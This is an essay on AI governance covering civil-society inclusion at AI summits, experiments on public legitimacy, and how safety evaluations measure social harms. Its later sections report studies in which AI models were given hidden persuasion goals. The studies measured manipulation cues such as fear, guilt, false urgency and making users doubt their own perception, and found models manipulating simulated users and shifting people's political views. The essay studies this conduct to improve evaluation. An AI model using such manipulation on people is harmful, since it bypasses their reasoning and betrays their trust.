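The Asilomar conference, a small meeting of experts on a single question, quickly produced usable rules. Twenty-five years later, one of the lawyers brought many of the organisers back, together with social scientists and ethicists. According to his account in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), those at the reunion agreed that the original meeting had succeeded only because its organisers had limited it to safety. Berg was also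 sceptical about repeating it with a wider range of views. InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering* quotes him predicting that an attempt at consensus would now end in acrimony and stalemate.

Even so, four non-scientists helped produce the agreement. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers, told Michigan Public (2025) that the lawyers had warned that others who knew less about the subject would step in if the scientists were not careful. The lawyers contributed knowledge of institutions that the biologists lacked.

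The narrow agenda of this meeting of technical experts also left out serious risks. GMWatch (2025), a site critical of genetic engineering, quotes the historian Charles Weiner as saying that the meeting excluded the genetic alteration of humans and possible abuses of the research. Many participants were worried about biological weapons, the most extreme risk of their technology. According to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), the organisers kept the topic off the agenda because they feared an alarmed reaction, and argued that a 1972 treaty already covered it. The Soviet Union had signed that treaty and sent three scientists to Asilomar, but was planning secret weapons work with the same techniques. An arms control expert could not have known about this work, but could have explained that a treaty without inspections gave little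 protection.

The scientific academies that organised three international summits on human genome editing invited a wider range of people. Speakers in Washington in December 2015 included historians, ethicists and social scientists, and they discussed eugenics, disability and inequality as well as safety. The organising committee concluded that it would be irresponsible to alter the genes of future children until the method was safe and there was "broad societal consensus" about the proposed use. The second condition concerned whether to do the work at all, whereas scientists at Asilomar had asked only how to do it safely. However, nobody established how to find out whether such a consensus existed.

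At the second summit, in Hong Kong in November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui defended an experiment that had already produced twin girls with edited genes. The organisers condemned it as irresponsible. They also called for a path towards properly run trials and no longer made broad social agreement a condition. Inviting a wider range of guests in 2015 had changed the wording of that year's statement, but the academies still controlled the text and could drop the condition three years later.

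Some social scientists objected to that control. *CRISPR Democracy*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, had already argued in 2015 that Asilomar was a poor model for governing gene editing. After the Hong Kong summit, the academies set up an international commission. *Democratic Governance of Human Germline Genome Editing* (Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha, 2019) called the commission premature because a single expert body would decide which questions the world discussed.

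Patients were more visible at the third summit, in London in March 2023. Victoria Gray, an American with sickle cell disease, described how a gene-editing treatment had relieved years of severe pain. In their closing statement, the organisers called for affordable access to such treatments and still judged it unacceptable to edit genes that children would inherit. Gray's account may have strengthened the call for access, but the high price of gene therapies was already well known.

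Asilomar was faster and more practical than the genome editing summits, but it had an easier task. Biologists could work out how to contain bacteria, and most of the people who wrote the rules would have to follow them. At the genome editing summits, biologists had no special knowledge of whether parents should be able to alter their children's genes. AI summits deal with both kinds of question, often in the same declaration. A small technical group can reasonably design a test for cyber attacks, but it should not choose which risks everyone else will discuss.

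### Whose expertise AI bodies count

The UK's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, used technical experience as a main measure of its progress. In the *third progress report*, its chair, Hogarth (2024), wrote that the institute's "core KPI" was its team's combined years of experience in frontier AI, which had risen from 150 to 168 between November 2023 and January 2024.

The measure suited an eight-month-old organisation that had to convince developers and potential recruits that a government could test advanced models. But an engineer who had spent three years at an AI company would presumably add three years to the total, while a sociologist with 20 years of research on how people come to trust machines might add none. The measure also gave the institute an incentive to hire from the companies whose models it tested. People with the right skills often work there, but former employees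 may share their old colleagues' assumptions about which risks matter.

The institute considered more than this number when hiring. In the same report, it announced that Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, would lead its work on AI's effects on society. It also listed these effects among its four areas of testing, so by its own account it needed knowledge that its main indicator did not measure.

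The United Nations has a broader body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN chose its 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, and they serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, according to the UN's *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. They come from all the UN's regions, but their disciplines are less varied. Based on the short biographies in the UN's *Panel Members*, 32 of the 40 work mainly in computing, AI or engineering. The other eight are two physicists, a physician, a philosopher, a journalist, an economist, a specialist in AI governance and a researcher on children's lives online.

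That researcher, Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, is the only member whose biography centres on social research. The economist, Leslie Teo, now leads development of a language model in Singapore. Four members work for Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, and no biography mentions a trade union.

The panel is broader than its members' job titles suggest. Aleksandra Korolova, a computer scientist at Princeton, studies the effects of AI on society, and several other members study how people use computers. By Collins and Evans's standard, such researchers can have expertise in social questions. But the panel is to report every year on AI's opportunities and impacts as well as its risks, and no member's biography mentions research on employment, crime or elections.

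The call for candidates may have contributed to this. CADE's *Launch of open call for Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* lists the expertise the UN wanted. It groups social sciences with health and climate, as fields in which people apply AI, and puts ethics, governance and risk assessment under a separate heading of related areas. A political scientist who studies how governments use AI, but doesn't build it, might have wondered whether to apply.

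### Training, advisers and translators

Outsiders can learn a good deal if they have time. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some gene-splicing research at local universities and asked a board of residents, none of them experts in the field, to examine the risks. After months of hearings, the board recommended that the work go ahead under the federal rules with a few extra precautions, a conclusion that many scientists could accept. The council agreed. A one-hour briefing on the morning of an AI summit would not teach outsiders as much.

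Hiring an adviser is quicker. When residents of New Bedford, Massachusetts, joined talks on cleaning up a polluted harbour, they hired a technical adviser, took part in the analysis and helped settle a years-long dispute. In Fernald, Ohio, a citizens' committee with its own consultants helped design the clean-up of a nuclear weapons plant. The US Department of Energy credited the committee's plan with saving $2 billion. Unlike the residents at Lipari, both groups also had a real part in the decision.

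Across Beierle's cases, access to technical knowledge was only weakly correlated with good outcomes (0.22, where 1 is a perfect correlation). One reason was that some well-informed groups could not influence the decision.

American agencies sometimes give community groups grants to hire their own experts, so the groups don't have to rely on the agency's. An AI summit host could do the same for unions and rights groups. The groups should choose the advisers themselves, because an adviser chosen by the host or a developer might leave out doubts the groups need to hear.

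Collins and Evans argue that only one side needs to learn the other's language, and that this side must then take responsibility for combining what both know. In Cumbria, the scientists could have learned how hill farming works, but they showed little interest. Collins and Evans suggest that the farmers might therefore have done better with a go-between, such as a scientist from an environmental group who could put their case in technical terms.

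Social scientists can do this work if they know enough about both AI and the people affected. But they can distort what they pass on, so the people they speak for should be able to check the result.

The UN panel is also supposed to act as a translator. The United Nations says the panel's reports and briefs will make complex assessments accessible to all governments, which should help countries with few experts of their own. Like the International AI Safety Report, they carry knowledge from scientists to officials. Neither the panel nor the report has a comparable way for nurses or warehouse workers to share what they know with the scientists. The scientists could start by asking such people what would make a method fail before they settle on it.

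## Whether inclusion makes decisions more legitimate

Many people who want civil society at the summits would want it there even if it added no knowledge, because they think inclusion makes a decision legitimate. They may mean that people have a right to a say in decisions that affect them, or that the public will accept a decision more readily if affected people took part in making it.

People may have a right to take part in decisions that affect them, and including them may win public support, but either claim can be true without the other. Villagers may have a right to a hearing about a new harbour and still hate the harbour afterwards. A government may also win support for a bad plan by putting a popular charity on its committee. Davies combines the two claims when he argues that affected people must shape decisions about AI, because governance will otherwise "lack legitimacy and risk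 public backlash". Researchers can test whether excluding people leads to backlash, but the claim that they have a right to be included needs a moral argument.

### The right to a say

The moral argument for inclusion starts from the principle that people should have some influence over decisions that seriously affect their lives, which most supporters of democracy accept. Decisions about frontier AI may affect jobs, safety and privacy almost everywhere. If ministers and company executives make those decisions alone, they wrong everyone else, even if the decisions are good.

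In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore, a political theorist who works on citizens' assemblies, applies this to a statement that more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed in July 2026. The signatories called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI so that it benefits society. Landemore objected that society appeared in the statement "as a beneficiary, not as a participant".

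A right to a say does not include a right to a veto, and governments can reply that their citizens already have a say through voting. Voters can dismiss a minister but not the unelected director of a campaign group. Bernauer and Betzold (2012), in *Civil society in global environmental governance*, accept that many non-governmental organisations lack democratic legitimacy. Inviting these organisations may also give organised citizens a second chance to influence a decision, while everyone else has only a vote.

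Many people seem content for their own government to speak for them. Li (2025), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, surveyed people in the United States and China and found that both groups trusted their own government most on AI and the rival government least. But trust doesn't show that a government represents people democratically, since Chinese citizens cannot vote out their national government.

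The governments' reply is weakest for people outside the host country and the countries that lead in AI. Suppose a clerk in Nairobi loses her job to a model built in California. She has no vote in the United States or in the country hosting the summit. Her own government may attend, but it has no authority over the developer and little to offer in a negotiation, so her vote at home has little influence on the decision.

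This is a good reason to include more people from such countries, but not to invite another research institute from London or Washington. A Kenyan union that the clerk could join has a better claim to an invitation, as does an assembly whose members are chosen by lottery. Inviting more governments would help too, although a government can neglect its own minorities.

Landemore would start faster, by having AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from the technology. She concedes that a document based on an unrepresentative group would have limited legitimacy, but points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women and later generations corrected this. That precedent is a reason to keep improving an imperfect process, but it doesn't make the original exclusion acceptable. Her plan would also let AI companies collect and summarise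 the public's views on how to govern those same companies. She therefore wants online discussions between people, and later citizens' assemblies, to check and replace the first results.

### Experiments on the climate talks

Researchers can use survey experiments to test whether inclusion makes the public more accepting. They give randomly chosen groups different descriptions of the same institution and compare the answers.

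In *Effects of civil society involvement on popular legitimacy of global environmental governance*, Bernauer and Gampfer (2013) tested whether involving civil society makes the UN climate talks more legitimate in the public's eyes. They recruited a large international sample through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. *More Democratic Legitimacy through Civil Society Involvement in the UNFCCC Negotiations?* (Gampfer, 2013) describes their three experiments.

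In one experiment, participants chose five people to represent their country. Most picked a fairly even mix of government officials and people from civil society, which the researchers defined to include business associations. The researchers had told some participants beforehand that talks should be transparent and representative, and others that they should be effective, but this made no difference to the choices.

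In another experiment, half the participants saw a delegation made up only of officials, and the other half saw one that also included an environmental group, a scientific institution and a business association. The two groups gave almost the same ratings for how transparent and representative the talks would be, and for whether the delegation had the skills to reach a good agreement.

The results were different when participants learned that a delegation's membership would change. Some rated a mixed delegation, then read that civil society would lose its places from the following year, and their ratings fell sharply. Others first saw a delegation of officials, then read that civil society would join it, and their ratings rose substantially. Gampfer gives no figures for either shift.

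People may have little idea what a normal delegation looks like, so they notice an absence only when someone points it out. For AI summits, this suggests the public would compare each host with the last one. New Delhi let anyone register for most of its summit, while Geneva will admit people to its core summit by invitation. Switzerland could lose some approval for that, but only among people who hear about the difference, whereas the experiment made such differences obvious to its participants.

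The experiment may also exaggerate the effect. Participants gave a second rating immediately after reading about the change, so they could guess that the researchers expected a different answer. People who do paid tasks online are not a representative sample of any country. Participants also rated a delegation, not an agreement they disliked, so the results don't show that inclusion makes people accept a decision that goes against them.

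### Experiments on other international organisations

*Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) used better samples. Its survey, run in late 2016, covered about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States, with quotas to match each population. Participants read one sentence of praise for the UN's work on armed conflict, its work on climate change, or the International Monetary Fund. They then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10. A control group gave a rating without reading any praise.

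The table shows how much each kind of praise raised average confidence compared with the control group.

| What participants read | All three subjects | Climate only |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation meets in public | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| It responds on time | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| All countries have an equal say | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Its actions strengthen democracy | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Its actions are effective | 0.37 | 0.16 |
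| Its actions benefit everyone equally | 0.38 | 0.20 |

All six effects across the three subjects were statistically significant but modest. An increase of 0.43 is equivalent to 43 in every 100 people raising their rating by one point while the rest keep theirs the same. None of the effects for climate was significant.

Meeting in public and responding on time raised confidence by almost the same amount, and the difference is well within the margin of error. A host that made its summit more open but much slower might therefore see no overall gain in confidence, although openness need not cause much delay.

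This experiment is only indirect evidence about civil society, because participants read that meetings were public, not that unions or rights groups took part in them. An organisation can broadcast a meeting without letting outsiders speak.

It is also hard to predict which of the three subjects AI summits would resemble. Dellmuth and colleagues suggest that the climate results may be weak because people already knew about the climate talks, or because the UN has little authority over climate policy. Most people probably know very little about AI summits, so new information might affect them strongly. But the summits have even less authority than the climate talks, so people may not care how they work.

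*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) comes closer to testing whether people accept decisions they dislike. All 181 participants encountered decisions that went against their stated preferences. Some explored an interactive display of other people's views and personal experiences, which an AI interviewer had collected. Exploring the display increased their trust and made the decisions seem more legitimate to them. The sample is small, and participants saw why others disagreed with them, which they could not learn from a summit's guest list.

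### Experiments on who should govern AI

None of the recent experiments on AI governance included questions about a summit or varied whether civil society organisations took part, but they do show what else people care about.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared pairs of proposals for regulating AI. The proposals differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international.

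Participants chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. Their preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large. These also varied by country. Brazilians slightly preferred firms, Chinese participants preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference between national and international ones. A summit that agreed on stronger safety rules might therefore gain more public approval than one that only invited a wider range of groups. But the experiment did not offer participants rules written with unions, researchers or citizens, so it cannot directly compare the effect of safety aims with that of inclusion.

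Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, surveyed 45,135 people in six countries, including the United States and China, in the summer of 2024. They varied how many countries joined an AI agreement (from 40 to 160), who wrote it, how countries enforced it and what it covered. Participants strongly preferred agreements with more countries and preferred the UN to lead. This is some evidence that the public would dislike a small core group of governments, although the smallest group in the experiment was much larger than the 16 members the Oxford memo suggested.

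In *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked who should hold decision-makers to account when a public body uses AI. Their 978 participants, recruited through a Chinese survey platform, considered citizens more legitimate in this role than political leaders or experts. The scenario concerned social welfare, so the result is weak evidence about international negotiations, but it suggests public support for letting outsiders check whether officials keep their promises.

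An ordinary survey can also show whom people trust, but not what would change their minds. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate advanced AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who named someone, more than half chose a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business. The survey did not offer civil society as an option.

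Researchers could directly test whether inclusion makes a decision seem more legitimate by describing to study participants a summit decision they oppose. Some would read that unions and rights groups were absent, others that these groups attended, and others that they attended and changed a clause. Comparing the responses to the last two versions would show whether people see the decision as more legitimate when these groups influence it than when they only attend.

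### Approval without influence

In Bernauer and Gampfer's experiment, participants gave higher ratings when they read that civil society would join a delegation, though they were not told whether the negotiators would listen. If the public reacts to AI summits the same way, a host could gain approval by inviting organisations and then ignoring them.

Officials could finish a declaration, invite 30 organisations to discuss it on a panel, and then truthfully announce that 30 organisations took part. A newspaper reader may assume that at least one of them would have objected to a bad text. Several may have objected, but the declaration would not record it.

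The New Delhi summit shows how far the official account can differ from that of participants. Governments formally recognised multistakeholder cooperation in the declaration, according to the Global Network Initiative, but civil society could not attend the leaders' day. JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026) reported that a coalition of digital rights groups complained that the summit had not meaningfully used recommendations from grassroots organisations.

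Lünich and Starke (2026), in *The public legitimacy of artificial intelligence governance*, reviewed surveys from several countries and warn that superficial public involvement also risks a backlash. Aaronson and Moreno expect the unanswered consultations they studied to win governments little trust, but they did not measure this.

A host may gain approval at first and lose it when participants say publicly that nobody listened. Organisations therefore keep some power even when they cannot change the declaration, as long as they remain free to criticise it. A host acting in good faith could list attendees separately from endorsers.

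### Attending or boycotting

No organisation appears to have publicly announced a boycott of an AI summit, but some have considered staying away. Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) asked "Should we even engage?" in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, an AI Now Institute essay written before the New Delhi summit. They objected that summits take time from national and local campaigns, that their organisation is opaque, and that consultations are often only a formality. They also feared that approving voluntary promises would create an "illusion of progress" while companies carried on as before.

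Gupta doubted that even a good declaration would change what the host did at home. When India hosted the G20 in 2023, governments adopted a framework for digital public services that included human rights and transparency. Around the same time, India passed a data protection law that, in his account, lets the government exempt public bodies without clear limits. He still respected the people who went to New Delhi to argue for rights.

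Deshmukh and colleagues decided that the summit was still worth using, because a host's slogans give campaigners something to argue about. They used France's theme of AI in the public interest, for example, to argue that public projects would fail unless governments also limited the power of the largest technology companies. They admitted that the news coverage focused mostly on President Emmanuel Macron promoting French AI companies.

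Attending can also bring critics into contact with people they would not otherwise meet. Deccan Herald's *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public* describes Bletchley as exclusive but credits it with bringing AI's advocates "face-to-face with their critics". Attending did not stop some of those critics from publicly attacking the summit's framing afterwards. Derechos Digitales, a Latin American rights group, attended the New Delhi summit and wrote in *AI Impact Summit* (2026) that participants wondered what the organisers meant by the "welfare" and "happiness" on their posters.

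Organisations can also put their effort into other work without refusing to attend a summit. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Action Summit in Paris* calls the summit a missed opportunity and describes how the organisation joined a separate coalition of more than 100 civil society organisations working to make AI sustainable.

A boycott puts pressure on a host only if people notice it. Journalists would probably ask why if a union confederation with millions of members stayed away, but the host could replace a research institute of a dozen staff with someone less critical. Small organisations would have to act together, and those that most need contact with officials would have the strongest reason to attend anyway. In the climate experiment, ratings fell sharply when civil society lost its places, which suggests that a visible absence can hurt a host. But those organisations had not chosen to leave,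 and the public may blame a group that walks out.

The risk of lending approval also differs between participants. People may take a union leader's presence as a sign that her members consent, so she has more reason to set conditions than a sociologist presenting her findings, who speaks only for herself and can publish them whatever the ministers decide.

An organisation that is unsure whether to attend can set conditions. Before the Geneva summit, it could ask to see a draft declaration while the text can still be changed, to receive a written answer to its proposals, and to remain free to publish its objections. It should announce these conditions early in 2027, so that the host has time to meet them and any refusal is public well before the summit opens in June.

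## What safety evaluations measure and where social science enters

A company's promise to respect a risk threshold means little until somebody decides what to measure. Most safety tests score a model's output, which works well when the output itself is dangerous, as with working malicious code. These tests work less well when the danger depends on what people do with the output, so researchers have to study people as well as models.

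### The model, its users and society

Suppose people ask a chatbot for the deadline to register to vote, and it sometimes gives them the wrong date. An evaluator could test the model alone by asking it 1,000 questions about registration rules and counting the wrong answers. She could also recruit several hundred people who plan to register, let them consult the chatbot, and record how many believe a wrong date and how many check it elsewhere. Or she could study a whole region to see whether registrations fell where many people use the chatbot, or whether voters lost trust in the election office when its dates disagreed with the chatbot's.

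Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, call these three objects of evaluation "capability", "human interaction" and "systemic impact". They use misinformation in general as their example. They borrowed the idea from safety engineering. Engineers used to check each component separately, but complex systems could still fail because of how components and operators interacted.

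A capability score can rank a more harmful model above a less harmful one. Suppose model A gives a wrong date in 4% of its answers, but words them so cautiously that only a quarter of the people who see a wrong date believe it. It misleads 1% of its users. Model B gives a wrong date in only 2% of its answers, but words them so confidently that 80% of the people who see a wrong date believe it, so it misleads 1.6%. Model B makes half as many errors but does more harm, and only studying users would reveal this.

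The effect on society depends on facts that neither study covers. The errors may hardly matter if the election office sends every household a letter with the right date, but they may matter a great deal if the office has closed its telephone line and refers callers to the chatbot.

Evaluators can save money by having a second AI model play the user, but simulated users do not behave like real ones. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, found that the model tested tried to manipulate simulated users more often than it tried to manipulate real people. Simulated users also cannot show how many real people would have changed their minds.

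Some effects of AI systems appear only after release. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with medicine, where an American database of reported side effects helped reveal heart inflammation in some young men after COVID-19 vaccination. Health authorities then adjusted the recommended dosage for that group. Findings from use can also improve pre-release tests. For example, if programmers keep misunderstanding a model's correct code, testers can start checking whether its code is easy to read as well as whether it runs.

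The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) objects that AI safety institutes mostly test models, while the public uses products built on them. A drug regulator knows roughly how patients will take a medicine, but companies can build both a homework tutor and a benefits adviser on the same language model, and small changes in a product can undo the safety features that an AI safety institute tested. The objection applies less to dangerous knowledge, because a model that can explain how to make a weapon has that ability in every product unless something blocks it.

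Few safety evaluations studied users or society when researchers last counted. Google DeepMind (2023) reported that 85.6% of the safety evaluations it had collected concerned capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. Weidinger and Raji's group cite a later count, up to December 2023, in which less than 6% of evaluations considered how people interact with AI. Both counts are now three years old. They also weight a quick multiple-choice test and an experiment with 10,000 people equally, so they are a poor measure of how much researchers had learned from each kind of evaluation.

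### From an idea to a number

Evaluators can easily count the wrong dates in a model's answers because people can agree on the right ones. They also want to measure things such as bias, manipulation and respect, but people disagree about what these words mean. In *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025), Wallach, Desai and colleagues point out that social scientists have dealt with this problem for more than fifty years in measuring concepts such as democracy and media bias. They adapt a framework that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. Most of Wallach's co-authors work at Microsoft Research.

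The framework has four levels. The first is the "background concept", which is everything people might mean by a word. Researchers narrow it to an explicit definition, then build an instrument, such as a questionnaire or a set of instructions for people who label text. They apply the instrument to data to get measurements, the fourth level. Finally, they check validity, which is how well a test measures what it is said to measure.

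Wallach and colleagues use the example of text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every kind of insult, so researchers first have to narrow it. They might cover only women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and start from an existing definition of demeaning text as text that dehumanises or offends people or threatens their dignity.

That definition is still too vague to use for counting. Research in fields such as social psychology and sociolinguistics suggests more specific patterns to look for, such as comparing a group to animals, objects or a disease. The researchers can then count how often each pattern occurs in a model's answer and add up the counts to get a score. An answer that compares older people to worn-out furniture and disabled people to an illness would score two.

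Even adding up the patterns involves a judgement, because it treats them all as equally bad. An answer with two comparisons to furniture therefore scores higher than one that calls a group a disease. Researchers who disagree could weight the patterns differently, but they would have to justify their weights too.

The researchers then choose a measuring instrument. If people will do the counting, the researchers have to decide which people to use. Sociolinguists are good at recognising the patterns. Members of the groups may notice insults that others miss, and online workers are cheapest but need more training. All of them need written instructions with examples and counterexamples, which the researchers should test on a small sample to find ambiguities.

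The researchers also have to choose which of the model's answers to score. A thousand answers to ordinary requests for recipes and letters would probably contain much less demeaning text than a thousand answers to prompts that try to provoke it. Both counts could be correct, but a developer that published the lower one without explaining the sample would mislead its readers.

Wallach and colleagues then propose seven checks, which ask different questions about the same score.

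| Check | Question about the score for demeaning text |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Does it look reasonable to a colleague, who might notice that the patterns leave out common slurs? |
| Content validity | Does the definition cover the important parts of the idea, and does the instrument follow the definition? |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with another method, such as software trained to find the same patterns? |
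| Discriminant validity | Does it differ from a score for something else, such as general hostility? |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts, such as whether the user's request mentioned one of the groups? |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it fit what researchers already know, for instance that demeaning text often leads to complaints? |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? Would a filter suppress disabled people's writing about their own lives? |

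No score is likely to pass all seven perfectly. Wallach and colleagues admit they have no definitive answer to how much validity is enough, but they want stronger evidence when more depends on the result. They also respond to computer scientists who think the procedure is too much trouble, arguing that those who already think carefully about their assumptions should find it easy to write them down, and that others can then check them.

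### Objecting to a definition

Writing the definition down separately from the instrument gives people outside the field a chance to object. A disabled woman may be unable to judge the software that counts demeaning phrases, but she can read a plain-language list of patterns and say what is missing. Wallach and colleagues give the example of calling people with disabilities "inspirational". Many disabled people find the word demeaning when strangers apply it to someone who has merely gone to work or done the shopping, though an engineer might take it for a compliment.

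Evaluators often skip the step of turning a general definition into a detailed one. Wallach and colleagues criticise StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotypes, for going straight from a general definition to collecting examples. The online workers who helped build the tests had to use their own idea of a stereotype, and could reasonably disagree about whether a generalisation that is true on average counts as one. Anyone who objects to the result has to work through thousands of sentences, because there is no detailed definition to dispute.

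Evaluators should not accept every objection. If they add "inspirational" to the list, the score will also include a disabled athlete calling her coach inspirational, and other disabled people may like the word. Someone still has to settle such disagreements, and a written definition at least lets readers see how they were settled.

Evaluators need this advice before they build the instrument. People who first see the definition after a developer has trained its staff and labelled 50,000 answers have little chance to change it, like summit guests who first read a declaration after governments have agreed to it.

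### Measuring manipulation

People use "manipulation" for advertising, blackmail, flattery and lies. Akbulut and colleagues defined it more narrowly, as influence that deliberately bypasses a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. On this definition, persuading someone with sound reasons and good evidence is not manipulation.

The EU's AI Act is narrower still, prohibiting manipulative techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. If a chatbot frightened a man into buying a cheap, useless food supplement, Akbulut and colleagues would count that as manipulation, but it might well be legal under the Act. A developer could therefore report a high rate of manipulation and still comply with the Act.

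The researchers turned their definition into eight things to look for in a model's answers:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other people or groups
- making the user doubt her surroundings
- making her doubt her own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The researchers gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and used another AI model to mark these cues in its answers. They had first compared that model's judgements with labels from people. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's answers when they also told it to use the cues, and in 8.8% when they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

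If these cues make a model influential, people should change their minds more often when it uses more of them. The study had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, who considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. A third talked to the model instructed to manipulate, a third talked to the model given only the goal, and the rest read cards with one-sided arguments.

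In the policy conversations, where the researchers counted the cues, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did. The two versions did not differ significantly in how many minds they changed, although one used the cues more than three times as often. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change, and maligning others with more. These correlations are exploratory, because the researchers tested many without correcting for the number of tests.

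The number of cues is therefore a poor guide to a model's influence. It may still be worth reporting, since Akbulut and colleagues argue that an attempt to manipulate someone wrongs that person even if it fails. Their measure of influence counts everyone who changed their mind, whether they accepted a good argument or the model tricked them. In the framework's terms, it has weak discriminant validity as a measure of manipulation.

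Results in India also differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. An institute that tests a model only on British volunteers learns mainly about Britain, even though the company will also sell the model in India.

Before choosing the eight cues, the researchers consulted independent experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. People who have experienced manipulation might have suggested other cues. For example, a woman who lost her savings to a man she met online could tell the researchers that he never frightened or shamed her but was kind to her for four months, which most of the eight cues would not capture. The researchers list companionship and romance among the settings they did not test.

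### What developers and outsiders report

Developers usually publish some test results when they release a model. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025; published in the 2026 proceedings of the machine-learning conference ICML) examines how much these reports contain about social impact. It covers 186 developer reports from the time of release and 248 later sources. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from outsiders, 17 from developers testing their own models, and 20 from developers who tested both their own and other companies' models.

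The study covers seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. It scored each report from 0 to 3 on each subject. A report got 0 if it did not mention the subject, 1 for a vague statement such as "we check for bias", 2 for a result without enough explanation, and 3 for a result with enough detail to understand it.

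Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. Among 16 developers compared, Google had the highest average, 1.30. The developers' overall average apparently includes some reports from after release, because the averages at release were 0.36 for government developers, 0.56 for industry and 0.77 for academic developers.

Part of the gap between developers and outsiders comes from how the researchers collected their sources. They found outside studies by searching for evaluations of each subject, and kept only peer-reviewed papers and public leaderboards. A study of bias would describe its test in detail, and a paper that did not cover bias would not have turned up. Developers' reports were included whether or not they covered the subject. The low scores for developers are therefore more informative than the size of the gap.

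The study also leaves out reports by bodies such as the UK institute and METR, because they concern other dangers, such as biological weapons. It therefore cannot show that developers neglect safety in general. The researchers did not judge the quality of the evaluations, so a detailed account of a badly designed test could get full marks. They also excluded effects on people and society that depend on how a model is used, so even this study of social impact covers little of what Weidinger and colleagues meant by human interaction and systemic impact.

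Some developers now report less than they used to. Meta gave detailed results on bias for its early language models but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent one in the sample. Reporting on environmental impact fell after the third quarter of 2023. Developers had already shown that they could measure both, so they probably chose to report less.

Ten interviews with people from companies and non-profits that build models support this explanation. One company employee described bias as something "we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said the environment had become a "touchy subject", so companies avoided looking bad by reporting nothing. The first employee also said that companies often run evaluations only when they help sell the product, affect business figures or are required by regulation. Ten people cannot represent the whole industry, but they had little apparent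 reason to invent such unflattering explanations.

Outsiders can fill some of the gaps, since anyone with access to a model can test it for bias. But only the developer knows how much electricity it used in training or what it paid the people who labelled its data, and just 8% of developers' reports at release mentioned those workers. A rule requiring developers to disclose these figures could solve this, but better outside research would not.

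### An experiment with 76,977 people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest studies of what happens when people use AI. For its three experiments on political persuasion, the UK institute and several universities recruited 76,977 adults in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025. *Science* published the results in December 2025.

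Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Most then discussed it for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 AI models instructed to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The experiments covered 707 political issues, and the researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values or giving many facts.

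| Comparison | Effect on opinion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Talking to GPT-4o (March 2025 version) instead of having no persuasive conversation | 11.8 |
| Talking to GPT-4o (August 2024 version) instead of having no persuasive conversation | 8.6 |
| Talking to GPT-4o instead of reading a short message it had written | 2.9 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
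| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model (estimate) | 1.6 |
| Giving the model personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

When the researchers followed up with participants in the first experiment a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Every figure in this table describes a change in people, so a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of questions with automatic scoring, could not have produced any of them. In the experiments, personal information made almost no difference to how persuasive the models were, while two versions of the same model, probably about the same size, differed far more. Many people had worried that AI would persuade voters by tailoring its arguments to their personal data. A benchmark could easily have scored models on this, and might therefore have led evaluators to focus on the wrong danger.

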